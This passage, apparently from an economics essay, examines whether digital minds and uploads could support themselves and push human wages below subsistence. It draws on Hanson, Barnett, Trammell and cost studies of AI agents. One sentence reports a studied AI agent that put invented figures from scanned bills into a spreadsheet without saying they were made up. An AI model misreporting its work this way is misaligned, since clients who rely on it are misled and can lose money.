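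Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. So far, revenue from Anthropic's AI easily covers the cost of running it and nearly covers its full cost, but revenue would have to keep growing fast to pay for the computing capacity on order.

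### A company's budget and a population's

Anthropic's revenue is what customers pay for access to its models, which may be quite different from the value of the work. If an agent does a $633 project for $150, the client keeps most of the gain. A digital mind selling its own labour might be able to charge more, in which case Anthropic's revenue understates what it could earn. But some companies may be paying for AI that isn't yet worth the money. OnlyCFO doubts that most of Anthropic's customers are seeing the faster growth or lower costs that would justify their bills. If those customers cut back, revenue would fall even though the models were just as capable.

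The costs don't match those of a population of digital minds either. Such a population would not need to match employees' donations, but it might need to pay for things that Anthropic's models do without, such as free time for uploads. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Suppliers with a stake in a customer's success may offer it better terms than a group of independent minds could get.

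A company can also survive losses that a worker without savings could not. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover operating losses of $567 million a quarter for more than 60 years. Its accounts also combine every kind of work, so profits from agents that write software could hide losses from agents that design jewellery. If each agent had to support itself, the jewellery designers would have to find other work or shut down.

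The prices in the accounts also reflect a shortage of computing. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, which helps it charge far more than its running cost. Prices have already begun to fall, and cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. As the hardware it has ordered arrives and rivals add their own, Anthropic will be able to run many more copies, but it will probably earn less from each one.

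## How many digital minds an economy can support

Whether a digital mind can support itself depends partly on how many others there are. While digital minds are rare, one that costs $3 an hour to run and earns $30 can easily support itself. But each copy adds to the supply of labour and lowers the price of the next hour of work. Testing one agent at today's prices, as the freelance projects did, can't show whether a billion agents could cover their costs.

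### One willing lawyer

Hanson's 1994 argument requires only one upload who is willing to be copied. Suppose an uploaded contract lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living at $8 an hour, out of which the copy would pay for its hardware, and the going rate for contract lawyers is $30. She keeps agreeing to new copies as their competition lowers the going rate, until it reaches $8.

Most lawyers may find the idea repugnant, but their refusal doesn't keep the wage from falling. If ten others would allow copying only at $20 or more, they stop making copies when the wage drops below $20, and she continues. The wage ends up near the lowest figure that any capable lawyer willing to be copied will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of her. If an equally good lawyer would accept $5, the wage falls to $5.

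Copies can also enter professions in which no upload has experience. Some of the lawyer's copies will become accountants if accountants earn enough above her minimum to repay the cost of retraining. This removes most of the extra pay for talent, because the most able worker can be as plentiful as any other. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson predicts that ems will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers will no longer cost much more than janitors.

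Hanson expected this to take time. Early uploads would lack good bodies, so janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. A million copies of one person might also be bad at work that needs a variety of ideas.

### The limits of values and of subsistence

Copying could end at either of Hanson's two limits. One is people's values, and the other is the subsistence level, below which a worker loses more in output than it saves by spending less. Suppose a copy produces $3.50 worth of work an hour, and spends $3 on hardware and 50 cents on rest and a pleasant virtual home. If it gave up the 50 cents, it might become so tired that it produced only $2.80, less than its hardware costs, so its subsistence level is $3.50 an hour.

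Few people who would make productive uploads would accept such low pay today, but Hanson expected copying to select for those who would. Copies would inherit their original's values almost perfectly, so copies of the people who accept the lowest pay would soon outnumber all others. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

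But he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money, and those who were too reluctant to copy themselves would become a shrinking minority. Over many rounds of copying, those who earned the best long-run return, including on leisure that made them more productive, would win out. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available.

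In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan objected that most of the people copied would be the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He was criticizing the book's assumption that ems behave much like ordinary humans, but his point strengthens the wage argument, since people like that would accept very low pay. For a trained AI, values hardly limit the number of copies, because its owner decides whether to run another.

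### An economy with a fixed amount of land

How many minds it takes to push the wage down to running cost depends on what else workers need. Suppose labour earns 70% of everything an economy produces and land earns the other 30%. Digital minds substitute one for one for humans, and tools and buildings keep pace with the number of workers, but the amount of land never changes. If *L* is the total amount of labour, with today's human workforce counted as 1, the hourly wage is:

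*w* = $30 × *L*^(−0.3)

The 0.3 is land's share of output. With ten times as much labour, each worker has a tenth of the land, and the wage halves.

| Labour (today = 1) | Hourly wage | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | 1 |
| 10 | $15.04 | 5 |
| 100 | $7.54 | 25 |
| 390 | $5.01 | 65 |
| 1,000 | $3.78 | 126 |
| 2,150 | $3.00 | 215 |

If a digital mind costs $3 an hour to run, copying continues until *L* is about 2,150 and output is about 215 times today's. Each mind then earns just enough to cover its running cost, with nothing left for scanning or training.

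The wage falls below $5 much earlier, when *L* is about 390. If a human needs $5 an hour to survive, humans can no longer live on their wages after that point. At a wage of $5, digital minds still earn $2 an hour more than they cost. Human work is worth less because each worker has so little land, even though humans are as skilled as before.

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so 2,150 times today's labour would be about 7.5 trillion workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers (range 400,000 to 300 million). OpenAI's models were producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens, a guess at how much a human thinks in a day, gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for a day of software tasks gives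 2.4 to 24 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and OpenAI has more hardware now. In the land example, 7 million extra workers would lower the wage by two cents.

Now suppose that, with *L* at 2,150, an invention doubles what every worker produces. The wage jumps to $6, which is twice the running cost, so copying starts again and continues until there is ten times as much labour and the wage is back at $3. Output is also ten times higher. If an invention instead halves the running cost, labour still grows tenfold, but the wage falls to $1.50.

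The number of digital minds depends heavily on the lowest wage they will accept. If no capable mind would work for less than $12, four times its running cost, copying would stop at about 21 times today's labour, and human wages would stay well above $5. Anything that kept the wage a few dollars above running cost would therefore matter a great deal to humans.

### What could hold copying back

A shortage of loans is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. Hanson suggested that lenders worried about default could refuse credit to any upload whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies, if the law allowed it. But a copy that can rent hardware for $3 an hour and earn $30 an hour can pay the rent out of its income. It would still need credit to train for a new profession, and someone would have to finance the data centre.

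Hanson assumes that there would be too many willing uploads for them to keep wages high by agreeing to limit copying. He told Gizmodo that the wage in each type of job would cover the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work.

Even a perfect cartel might not help humans much. If one organisation controlled every digital mind in the land example and wanted to maximise total surplus, it would stop copying at about 660 times today's labour. The wage would then be $4.28, still below the $5 humans need. The cartel wouldn't restrict numbers further because doubling the wage would mean giving up nine tenths of its workers. Two equal rivals, each choosing its numbers given the other's, would push the wage down to about $3.53.

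A cartel that cared more about each member's standard of living could aim for a higher wage, but it would need nearly every capable mind to cooperate. Each family of copies would have a strong incentive to cheat. If there were a thousand families of equal size, one that doubled its numbers would lower the wage by only 0.03% and almost double its own income.

Governments could forbid or limit copying. Hanson expected that, without a world government or strong treaties, some country would allow uploads anyway, so a ban elsewhere would only delay them. He accepts in *The Age of Em* that strong global coordination could keep numbers down, but only with a level of surveillance that would be hard to manage. Today's AI depends on large data centres, which are easier to find than a single hidden upload. While that remains true, limits may be more practical than Hanson thought.

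*Min Em Wage Enslaves*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that a minimum wage for ems would create an incentive to enslave them. If an em costs $3 an hour to run and the legal minimum is $10, anyone who can enslave one and take its pay gains $7 an hour, whereas at a wage of $3 they would gain nothing. The post compares ems to Russian peasants, whom the ruling class tied to the land when labour became scarce and free workers could have bargained for more.

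Hanson thought that politicians who felt forced to act should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them. In the land example, a tax of $2 an hour on each digital mind raises its cost to $5, so copying stops at *L* ≈ 390 and human wages are still just enough to live on. Output is 65 times today's instead of 215 times. The tax raises about $780 for every hour of human work, so if humans received the money, their wages would hardly matter. Hanson noted that if every copy counts as a person, such a tax awkwardly takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

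### Hanson's growth model

The land example shows where copying ends but not how fast it happens. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds time. Output in the model is:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

*A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour (humans plus the machines that can replace them), *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including factories and education. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, so 1% more labour adds about 0.25% to output. Because the three numbers add up to 0.77, which is less than 1, doubling labour, computers and other capital less than doubles output, as would happen if land were scarce.

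The growth rate of output, *g*, follows from how fast each input grows. Investors add factories and other capital until the return falls to the interest rate, which Hanson holds constant, so *K* grows at the same rate as output. Computers get cheaper at a rate *p*, which makes it worthwhile to buy more of them even if each one adds less, so *M* grows at *g* + *p*. Technology improves at a rate *a*, and the human population grows at a rate *h*. Adding up the contributions gives:

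*g* = *a* + α*h* + β*g* + γ(*g* + *p*)

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 34.7%. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

This changes once machines are cheap enough to compete with human workers. Investors can then buy labour in the same way as computers, so labour also grows at *g* + *p*, and the formula becomes:

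*g* = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − β − α − γ)

With the same numbers, the economy grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. The number of workers, human and digital, doubles about every ten months.

The wage must now equal the rental cost of the computer that could do the job, since a higher wage would attract more copies. That cost falls along with computer prices, so the wage halves every two years. Starting from $30, it would fall below $5 in a little over five years. General technology affects the number of minds but not the wage.

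### What the 45% depends on

Falling computer prices cause nearly all of the increase. If *p* is zero, growth with machine intelligence is only 4.3% a year, and the wage stops falling. The result therefore depends heavily on whether prices can realistically halve every two years. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, Hanson's formula implies that the economy would double in less than three months, a pace no factory could match. Uploads would gain much less, because they can't use most improvements in AI software.

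The growth rate also depends on Hanson's assumption that supply is instant, which he applies to factories and roads as well as computers. If capital other than computers could grow by only 5% a year because building takes time, growth with machine intelligence would be about 18%, which is still extraordinary but much less than 45%.

The assumption of a constant interest rate has a limited effect on this result. In an economy growing by 45% a year, people would expect to be much richer soon, so they would want a high return for saving. If interest rates rose from 8% to 45%, the rental cost of a computer, and with it the wage, would nearly double. After that, the wage would go back to halving every two years unless interest rates kept rising.

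The scarcity of the fixed inputs matters more. When Hanson raises α, β and γ by a fifth, so that they add up to 0.92, the economy doubles in less than six months. He also models an economy in which technology improves with experience of production. Before machine intelligence, that economy doubles every 16 years. Reducing the human share of output from 25% to 24.1% shortens the doubling time to 13 months, and reducing it to 24% makes growth accelerate without limit. The result shouldn't be treated as a forecast, because it changes so much with a tiny change in one number.

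The assumption that matters most for humans is that machines can replace them in every job. Hanson works out what happens if customers insist on humans for some services, perhaps because being served by a real person carries status, and those jobs continue to account for 5% of output. Growth slows somewhat, with the economy doubling every 27 months, but human wages rise with output per person, by roughly 30% a year, instead of halving every two years.

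In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. The human wage is then the machine's wage multiplied by the human advantage in the job that machines are just taking over. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if that advantage has a ceiling, but they could keep rising if it has none and increases quickly enough from job to job. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years, if the human advantage is three times larger at the end of that range than at the start and output per person grows by 22% a year.

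Hanson defended such high growth rates by citing his own extrapolation of past growth, which predicted, with a lot of uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. As of late 2026, it is still growing by a few percent a year.

### Barnett's forecast

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025), Matthew Barnett makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task. The argument is about returns to scale, meaning how output changes when all inputs grow together. Adding an exact copy of the Earth, with all its workers, machines and land, would double output and leave wages unchanged. But investment can produce more workers and machines without producing more land. Doubling everything except land less than doubles output, and wages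 fall.

Wages could also fall sooner, and more temporarily, if digital workers multiply faster than the infrastructure they need, because each one would then add less to output. Computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below what humans need to live on, because people die and the shortage of labour pushes wages back up. AGI removes this floor. When humans can no longer live on the wage, digital minds take over their jobs as long as the wage covers the digital minds' own costs, which might be much lower.

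Barnett thinks that technology could hold wages up for many years. More minds means more researchers, so innovation may speed up as the population grows. Suppose, in the land example, that 7 million digital minds can do everything humans can and that their number doubles every year. If productivity doesn't grow, the wage falls below $5 in about 18 years. If productivity grows by 10% a year, the wage first rises to about $57 in year 9, while digital minds are still fairly scarce, then falls back below $30 in year 17 and below $5 in year 33. Productivity would have to grow by about 23% a year to keep the wage from ever falling.

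Barnett expects physical limits to end this race eventually. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding minds lowers wages, as adding people did for most of history before the Industrial Revolution.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses that combine the chance that AGI arrives in time with the chance that it pushes wages that low. They also allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer humans, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. Barnett is forecasting only wages, and is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people may have other income.

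The argument from physical limits gives little support to the 100-year figure. At 1% a year, productivity would grow only 2.7-fold in a century, which is surely far from any limit. For wages to collapse by then, either AI has to speed up innovation so much that it runs out within a century, or copying has to outpace innovation while there is still plenty left to invent. The second seems more likely to me only in the sense that it requires less to happen, and the example above shows that it could take a few decades.

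### Is land scarce enough?

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that full automation needn't lower wages. If robots, equipment and everything else can expand together, a kilowatt-hour of electricity could produce a lot of valuable goods, and its price would rise to reflect that. A robot that does a person's work for a kilowatt-hour then wouldn't necessarily push down that person's pay. With perfect substitutes, wages reliably fall only if returns to scale are decreasing, a premise that people who expect lower wages often leave out. Trammell doubts that returns decrease by much, because natural resources currently receive a fairly small share of output.

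In the land example, if land's share is 5% instead of 30%, the wage doesn't fall to $5 until there is 3.7 quadrillion times as much labour as today. Even at ten watts each, that many minds would need about a third of the Sun's output. Energy would become scarce long before then, and its share of economic output would rise well above 5%. Trammell similarly treats constant returns as a reasonable approximation only if the economy doesn't change too much. Land and energy's small share of output today is therefore a good reason to doubt that wages will collapse soon, but it is a poor guide to wages in an economy with trillions of minds.

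Caselli and Manning (2019) argue in *Robot arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage and will raise the average wage if investment goods such as machines keep getting cheaper relative to consumer goods. Restrepo's model also gives a more hopeful result for wages.

Workers, however, gain from cheaper machines only if nobody else captures the benefit. In Hanson's growth model, the owners of whatever is in fixed supply can capture it. Investors can also capture it, even if nothing is in fixed supply. Trammell considers an economy in which capital can become either robots or the equipment that humans and robots use. If robots are expensive compared with equipment, automation raises wages. If they are cheap, investors put their money into robots, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. When equipment earns a third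 of output, halving the cost of a robot relative to equipment lowers the wage by about a fifth.

Barnett replied to Trammell that they agree about the conditions under which wages fall, and that he finds those conditions fairly plausible.

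## Absolute and relative productivity: which of them decides displacement

Falling wages are only one way digital minds could displace humans. A lawyer loses a *task* when someone or something else starts doing it. She loses *adequately paid work in general* when no job open to her pays enough to live on. She loses *land and energy* when others outbid her for a home, farmland or electricity. She loses her *share of wealth and power* when the property and influence of other people or digital minds grow faster than hers. Any of these can happen without the others.

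### Losing one thing and keeping the rest

AI has already taken over many tasks from people who may still have jobs. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults. One in five said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. Epoch AI warns that this doesn't necessarily mean AI has displaced whole workers. The survey couldn't measure job losses because it left out people who were out of work.

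A lawyer may also keep drafting contracts but, if the going rate falls far enough, earn too little to buy food. Barnett argues in an article for Epoch AI that a job can always exist for someone who will accept an arbitrarily low wage, so asking whether humans will have jobs after AGI is much less useful than asking whether those jobs will pay adequately.

People can lose their land and still find work, or lose their work and still own land. A tenant farmer whose landlord gets a better offer from a data centre developer loses the farm, but might earn more as an electrician on the building site. The landlord might have no skill that anyone will pay for, but live comfortably on the rent.

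People can get richer while their share of wealth or income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI always raises output per worker. Wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour, but in the paper's baseline case they rise, though more slowly than output. For instance, if output per worker rises from $50 to $60 an hour and the wage rises from $30 to $33, workers are paid 10% more, but their share of output drops from 60% to 55%. Hanson expected a more extreme outcome for people who decline to make copies of themselves, with their descendants rich but marginal. If a family's wealth doubles while the world's grows a hundredfold, the family ends up with a fiftieth of its former share.

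The rest of this section is about work, where the most common mistakes come from comparing how much humans and digital minds can do in an hour.

### Three workers and one price

Suppose three kinds of worker write the same standard contract, and customers can't tell who wrote the one they are buying. A human writes one an hour and needs $5 an hour to live. Mind A writes half a contract an hour but costs 50 cents an hour to run. Mind B writes ten an hour and costs $100 an hour to run.

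Each worker's break-even price is its hourly cost divided by its hourly output. The last three columns show its hourly earnings minus its hourly cost at different prices per contract.

| Worker | Contracts per hour | Cost per hour | Break-even price | Left over at $12 | Left over at $7 | Left over at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $2 | −$2 |
| Mind A | 0.5 | $0.50 | $1 | $5.50 | $3 | $1 |
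| Mind B | 10 | $100 | $10 | $20 | −$30 | −$70 |

At $12, all three can support themselves. At $7, only Mind A and the human can, and at $3, only Mind A can.

Whether a worker can support itself depends on its own output, its own cost and the price. At a price of $3, Mind A covers its cost whether or not any humans draft contracts. Displacement depends on how the workers' break-even prices compare. All three workers can stay as long as the price is $12. But Mind A is profitable at any price above $1, so its owners keep making copies, and the extra contracts push the price below $10 and then below $5. Mind A, the slowest of the three, therefore displaces the other two, starting with the most productive.

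Mind B has the largest surplus per hour in the $12 column, but it spends $100 to earn that $20. If both minds run on the same kind of hardware and have no other costs, the hardware for one Mind B could run 200 copies of Mind A, which would make 100 contracts an hour instead of ten.

Output per hour is an especially poor way to compare minds that run on computers, because an owner can change it by running them faster or slower. If Mind A ran 20 times as fast, it would match Mind B's ten contracts an hour, and its break-even price would still be $1. Hanson specifies in a footnote to his essay that the wages he expects uploads to compete over are per product, not per hour.

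These are running costs. If scanning or training added another $1 an hour, Mind A would need $3 per contract to cover its full cost.

Unlike the other two, the human has costs that continue when she stops working. An owner can switch Mind B off and stop paying for it, but she must earn $5 per working hour to cover food and rent for the whole week. If the price falls to $3, she might keep drafting contracts while her savings run down, because earning $3 is better than earning nothing. If another job pays $6, she will leave before the price falls to $5. The break-even price is therefore the lowest price at which a human can live on the work, but she may stop doing it at a higher or lower price.

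### "They are more productive, so they will replace us"

Mind B is a counterexample. It does ten times as much work as a human but still can't compete with one at any price below $10 per contract. To replace the human, it would have to cost less than $50 an hour, or make more than 20 contracts an hour at its current cost of $100.

Some AI agents in 2025 were in a similar position. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, to estimate what agents cost for each hour of work they would save a human software engineer. This is a break-even price per hour's worth of human work. A human engineer cost $120 an hour, while OpenAI's o3 model cost $40 at its cheapest. On tasks that take a human an hour and a half, about the longest o3 could do, it cost $350 per hour of human work and failed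 half the time. If a customer also paid for the failures, an hour's worth of successful work would cost about $700.

The other models were mostly cheaper. xAI's Grok 4 cost as little as 40 cents, and $13 near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had estimated them from an older model's prices. Even so, a single model can resemble Mind A on short tasks and Mind B on long ones. Ord concluded that agents will succeed at tasks in tests before it makes economic sense to use them for those tasks.

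A mind that is too expensive may not stay that way for long. If Mind B is a trained AI and its cost falls 13-fold a year, the recent pace reported by Epoch AI, its break-even price drops from $10 to $5.30 in three months and $2.80 in six. If it is an upload whose cost halves only every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's growth model, it needs two years to match the human's price. In both cases Mind B becomes competitive because its cost falls, while its productivity stays the same.

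Readers of Hanson's 1994 essay have made the same mistake. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes summarised the essay as arguing that machine-based people would be so much more capable than humans that most humans would lose their jobs. In a 2006 email debate with Hughes, Hanson replied that his case rested mainly on how cheap uploads would be, rather than on superior ability. An upload with exactly the same abilities as the lawyer it was copied from could still displace human lawyers if it could live on less.

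Making humans more productive can also protect them only up to a point. If better software doubled the human's output to two contracts an hour, her break-even price would fall to $2.50. She could then live on her work at $3 a contract, but not at $2, where Mind A still makes a profit.

### "They are less productive, so they cannot support themselves"

A digital mind could displace a human worker even if it works more slowly. Mind A, for example, takes two hours on a contract that a human finishes in one, but it can support itself while charging a fifth of the human's price.

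*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared 48 human freelancers with four AI agents on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. But the humans charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the researchers estimated average costs of $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs they could measure. Those two agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both long outdated.

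If the human always succeeds and the $2.39 agent succeeds half the time, the agent costs $4.78 per successful task, less than a fifth of the human's price. On that calculation, the agents could be much worse than humans at the work and still undercut them easily.

The calculation leaves out the cost of finding out which half succeeded. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a rule that includes it. Let *w* be the wage for a task that takes a human one hour, *m* the computing cost of an acceptable result, including failed attempts, and *v* the hours of human review and correction that each acceptable result needs. A firm uses AI if:

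*m* + *wv* ≤ *w*, or equivalently *m* ≤ (1 − *v*) × *w*

If a worker paid $30 an hour can do a task in an hour, or review an AI's work on it in 15 minutes, the AI gets the task when the computing costs $22.50 or less. At a wage of $10 an hour, that limit falls to $7.50, so humans can sometimes win a task back by accepting lower pay. If review takes as long as doing the task, using the AI saves nothing even when computing is free.

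With the agent that costs $4.78 per success, reviewers paid at the freelancers' rate could spend about 80% as long checking and correcting the work as a human would need to do the task from scratch, and the agent would still be cheaper.

Yet checking can take even longer than that. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who handed a whole task to AI worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they had to verify and debug its output. If that were typical, AI would not be worth using even if it were free. But only about three of the 48 recorded human work sessions involved handing over a whole task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who relied on AI this heavily were also less expert. In about nine other sessions, people used AI for single steps and worked 24.3% faster. A speed-up of that size would cut the human's break-even price in our example from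 $5 to about $4, plus whatever the AI cost.

### When a better product beats a cheaper one

The ranking by break-even price assumes that two half-contracts are as good as a whole one. This is reasonable if Mind A makes half a contract an hour because it is slow, but much less reasonable if it drafts one every hour and half of them are unusable.

If spotting bad drafts is free, the break-even price is still $1. If a human has to check each draft at a cost of $2, every usable contract requires two drafts and two checks. That comes to $5, which wipes out Mind A's advantage over the human. Making more copies doesn't help, because each draft needs its own check. Having copies check each other may not help much either, since copies of one mind are likely to miss the same things.

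Failures can be hard to spot. One agent in Wang and colleagues' study couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it put plausible ones in a spreadsheet without saying they were made up. A client who relied on that spreadsheet could lose far more than the $24.79 a human would have charged.

Firms can often pay for better quality, for instance by using a larger model, but each improvement tends to cost more than the last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a firm that buys accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. Depending on the task, the firm might automate all of it, leave part of it to humans, or not use AI at all because even the least accurate useful system costs more than it saves.

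Mind B can also survive by doing work of higher quality. If it is the only one of the three that can draft the contract for a complicated merger, Mind A's copies don't lower the price of merger contracts, and Mind B survives as long as clients pay at least $10 for each one. A human who used to draft merger contracts badly might lose that work to Mind B, the more productive mind, after all, if clients no longer accept her version at any price.

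### When customers want a human

Some clients might pay $8 for a human-drafted contract even when Mind A's version costs $1. They might enjoy dealing with a person, or the law might require a human's signature. Human-drafted contracts would then be a separate product with its own price, and the human could earn a living from the work even though her break-even price is five times Mind A's.

How many humans this protects depends on how many such clients there are. If they want 200 contracts an hour and 1,000 human lawyers are competing to draft them, the lawyers will bid the price down towards $5, and about 800 will have to find other work.

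### When someone else covers the loss

A mind can keep working for less than its break-even price if its owner pays the difference. At $7, Mind B loses $30 an hour, or $60,000 over a 2,000-hour working year. Matching a human's price of $5 would raise the loss to $50 an hour. Few owners would accept that indefinitely, but one who expects costs to fall by half every few months might accept it for a while to win customers.

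The same applies to humans. At a price of $3, a human would have enough to live on while doing the job if the government paid them $2 for each hour worked, or if they had $2 an hour in income from dividends or rent.

Taxes and wage laws work in the opposite direction by raising the digital mind's cost. In the debate with Hughes, Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising uploads' wages more than tenfold, because the incentive to evade the rules would grow too strong. A tenfold rise would be enough to keep our human competitive, since Mind A would then cost $5 an hour and need $10 per contract. But Hanson suggested an unregulated wage of perhaps $1 a year, and an upload paid $10 a year would still undercut any human.

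### When the cheap mind is scarce

A low running cost doesn't lower the price by itself. In *How safe are uploads*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Constant pointed out that Americans already earn far more than they need to survive. Mind A's owner can likewise charge $12 for a contract while that is the going rate. In reply, another commenter compared humans to draft horses after the arrival of motor vehicles. The amount of hauling grew, but horses could no longer earn their keep because machines hauled so much more cheaply. The comparison works only if there are enough machines, since a single truck would have put very few horses out of work.

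Suppose that 3,000 humans draft all the contracts, one an hour each, that the price is $12, and that customers buy another 1,000 contracts an hour for each dollar it falls. The price reaches $5 when customers are buying 10,000 an hour. Mind A then has to supply 7,000 of them, which takes 14,000 copies. If there is only enough hardware for 6,000 copies, the price settles at $9, and the humans earn less than before but still well above $5.

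Each copy then earns $4.50 an hour. Owners of the scarce hardware can raise the rent until it takes nearly all of that, which raises Mind A's break-even price from $1 to nearly $9. A shortage therefore protects humans by raising the price Mind A must charge to cover its costs.

The protection might not last long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, 6,000 copies would become 14,000 in just over eight months. But the article estimates that demand for AI output is growing faster, roughly tenfold a year. If other users outbid the contract-drafting business for new hardware, the number of copies of Mind A might hardly grow. The demand figure is very uncertain because it is based on total token counts, which don't show the size of the models that produced them.

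Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. The example gives the same result. If hardware rents double, Mind B's break-even price rises from $10 to $20, and Mind A's from $1 to $2. The human's stays at $5, so rents would have to rise fivefold before she could match Mind A.

The number of copies that the hardware can run also depends heavily on the kind of mind. Epoch AI estimates that the memory manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models. If each agent did as much in an hour as a human and worked all 168 hours of the week, together they would do the work of about 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour jobs, or 4% to 21% of the world's workers. With efficient open models, the same memory could run billions of agents. A hardware shortage therefore protects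 human workers much more from minds like B than from minds like A.

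## What comparative advantage does and does not guarantee humans

Several economists expect humans to stay employed however capable AI becomes, because hardware will be scarce and AI will be busy with more valuable work. Their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in something if making it means giving up less of other output than another producer would.

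### Hot dogs and buns

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries, then argues that it won't save humanity. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, and each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
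|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Without trade, Freedonia spends 18 hours on hot dogs and 8 on buns, and Sylvania spends 30 and 20. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and no buns. Both countries eat what they ate before, but Freedonia works one hour less and Sylvania five hours less.

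Both gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hot dogs, even though it makes them more slowly. If they trade two buns for one hot dog, Freedonia gives up 2 buns instead of the 2.25 it would forgo by making the hot dog itself, and Sylvania receives 2 buns instead of the 1.5 it could have made in the same time. Any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both.

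The proof requires only that the two ratios differ. If Sylvanians took exactly twice as long as Freedonians to make each good, a hot dog would take as long to make as 2.25 buns in both countries, and trade would save nobody any time.

Pay also has limits in the example. An hour of work makes 3.75 buns in Freedonia and one hot dog, worth two buns, in Sylvania, so Sylvanians earn 53% as much as Freedonians. At other prices that benefit both countries, they would earn between 40% and 60% as much.

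Trade can make people better off and still not give them enough to live on. Suppose the Sylvanians need all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive. If they can work 47 hours between them, trade saves their lives, but if they can work only 40, they starve even with it.

### The doctor and the engineer

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than humans at every task. His argument therefore doesn't depend on finding tasks that machines will never master. People have often listed such tasks to reassure workers, but *What will remain for people to do* points out that machines have often gone on to master them.

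In Smith's example, a unit of compute running an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same unit could produce $2,000 running an AI electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the human keeps the job despite producing a fifth as much value as the AI doctor. He compares this to a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from deals.

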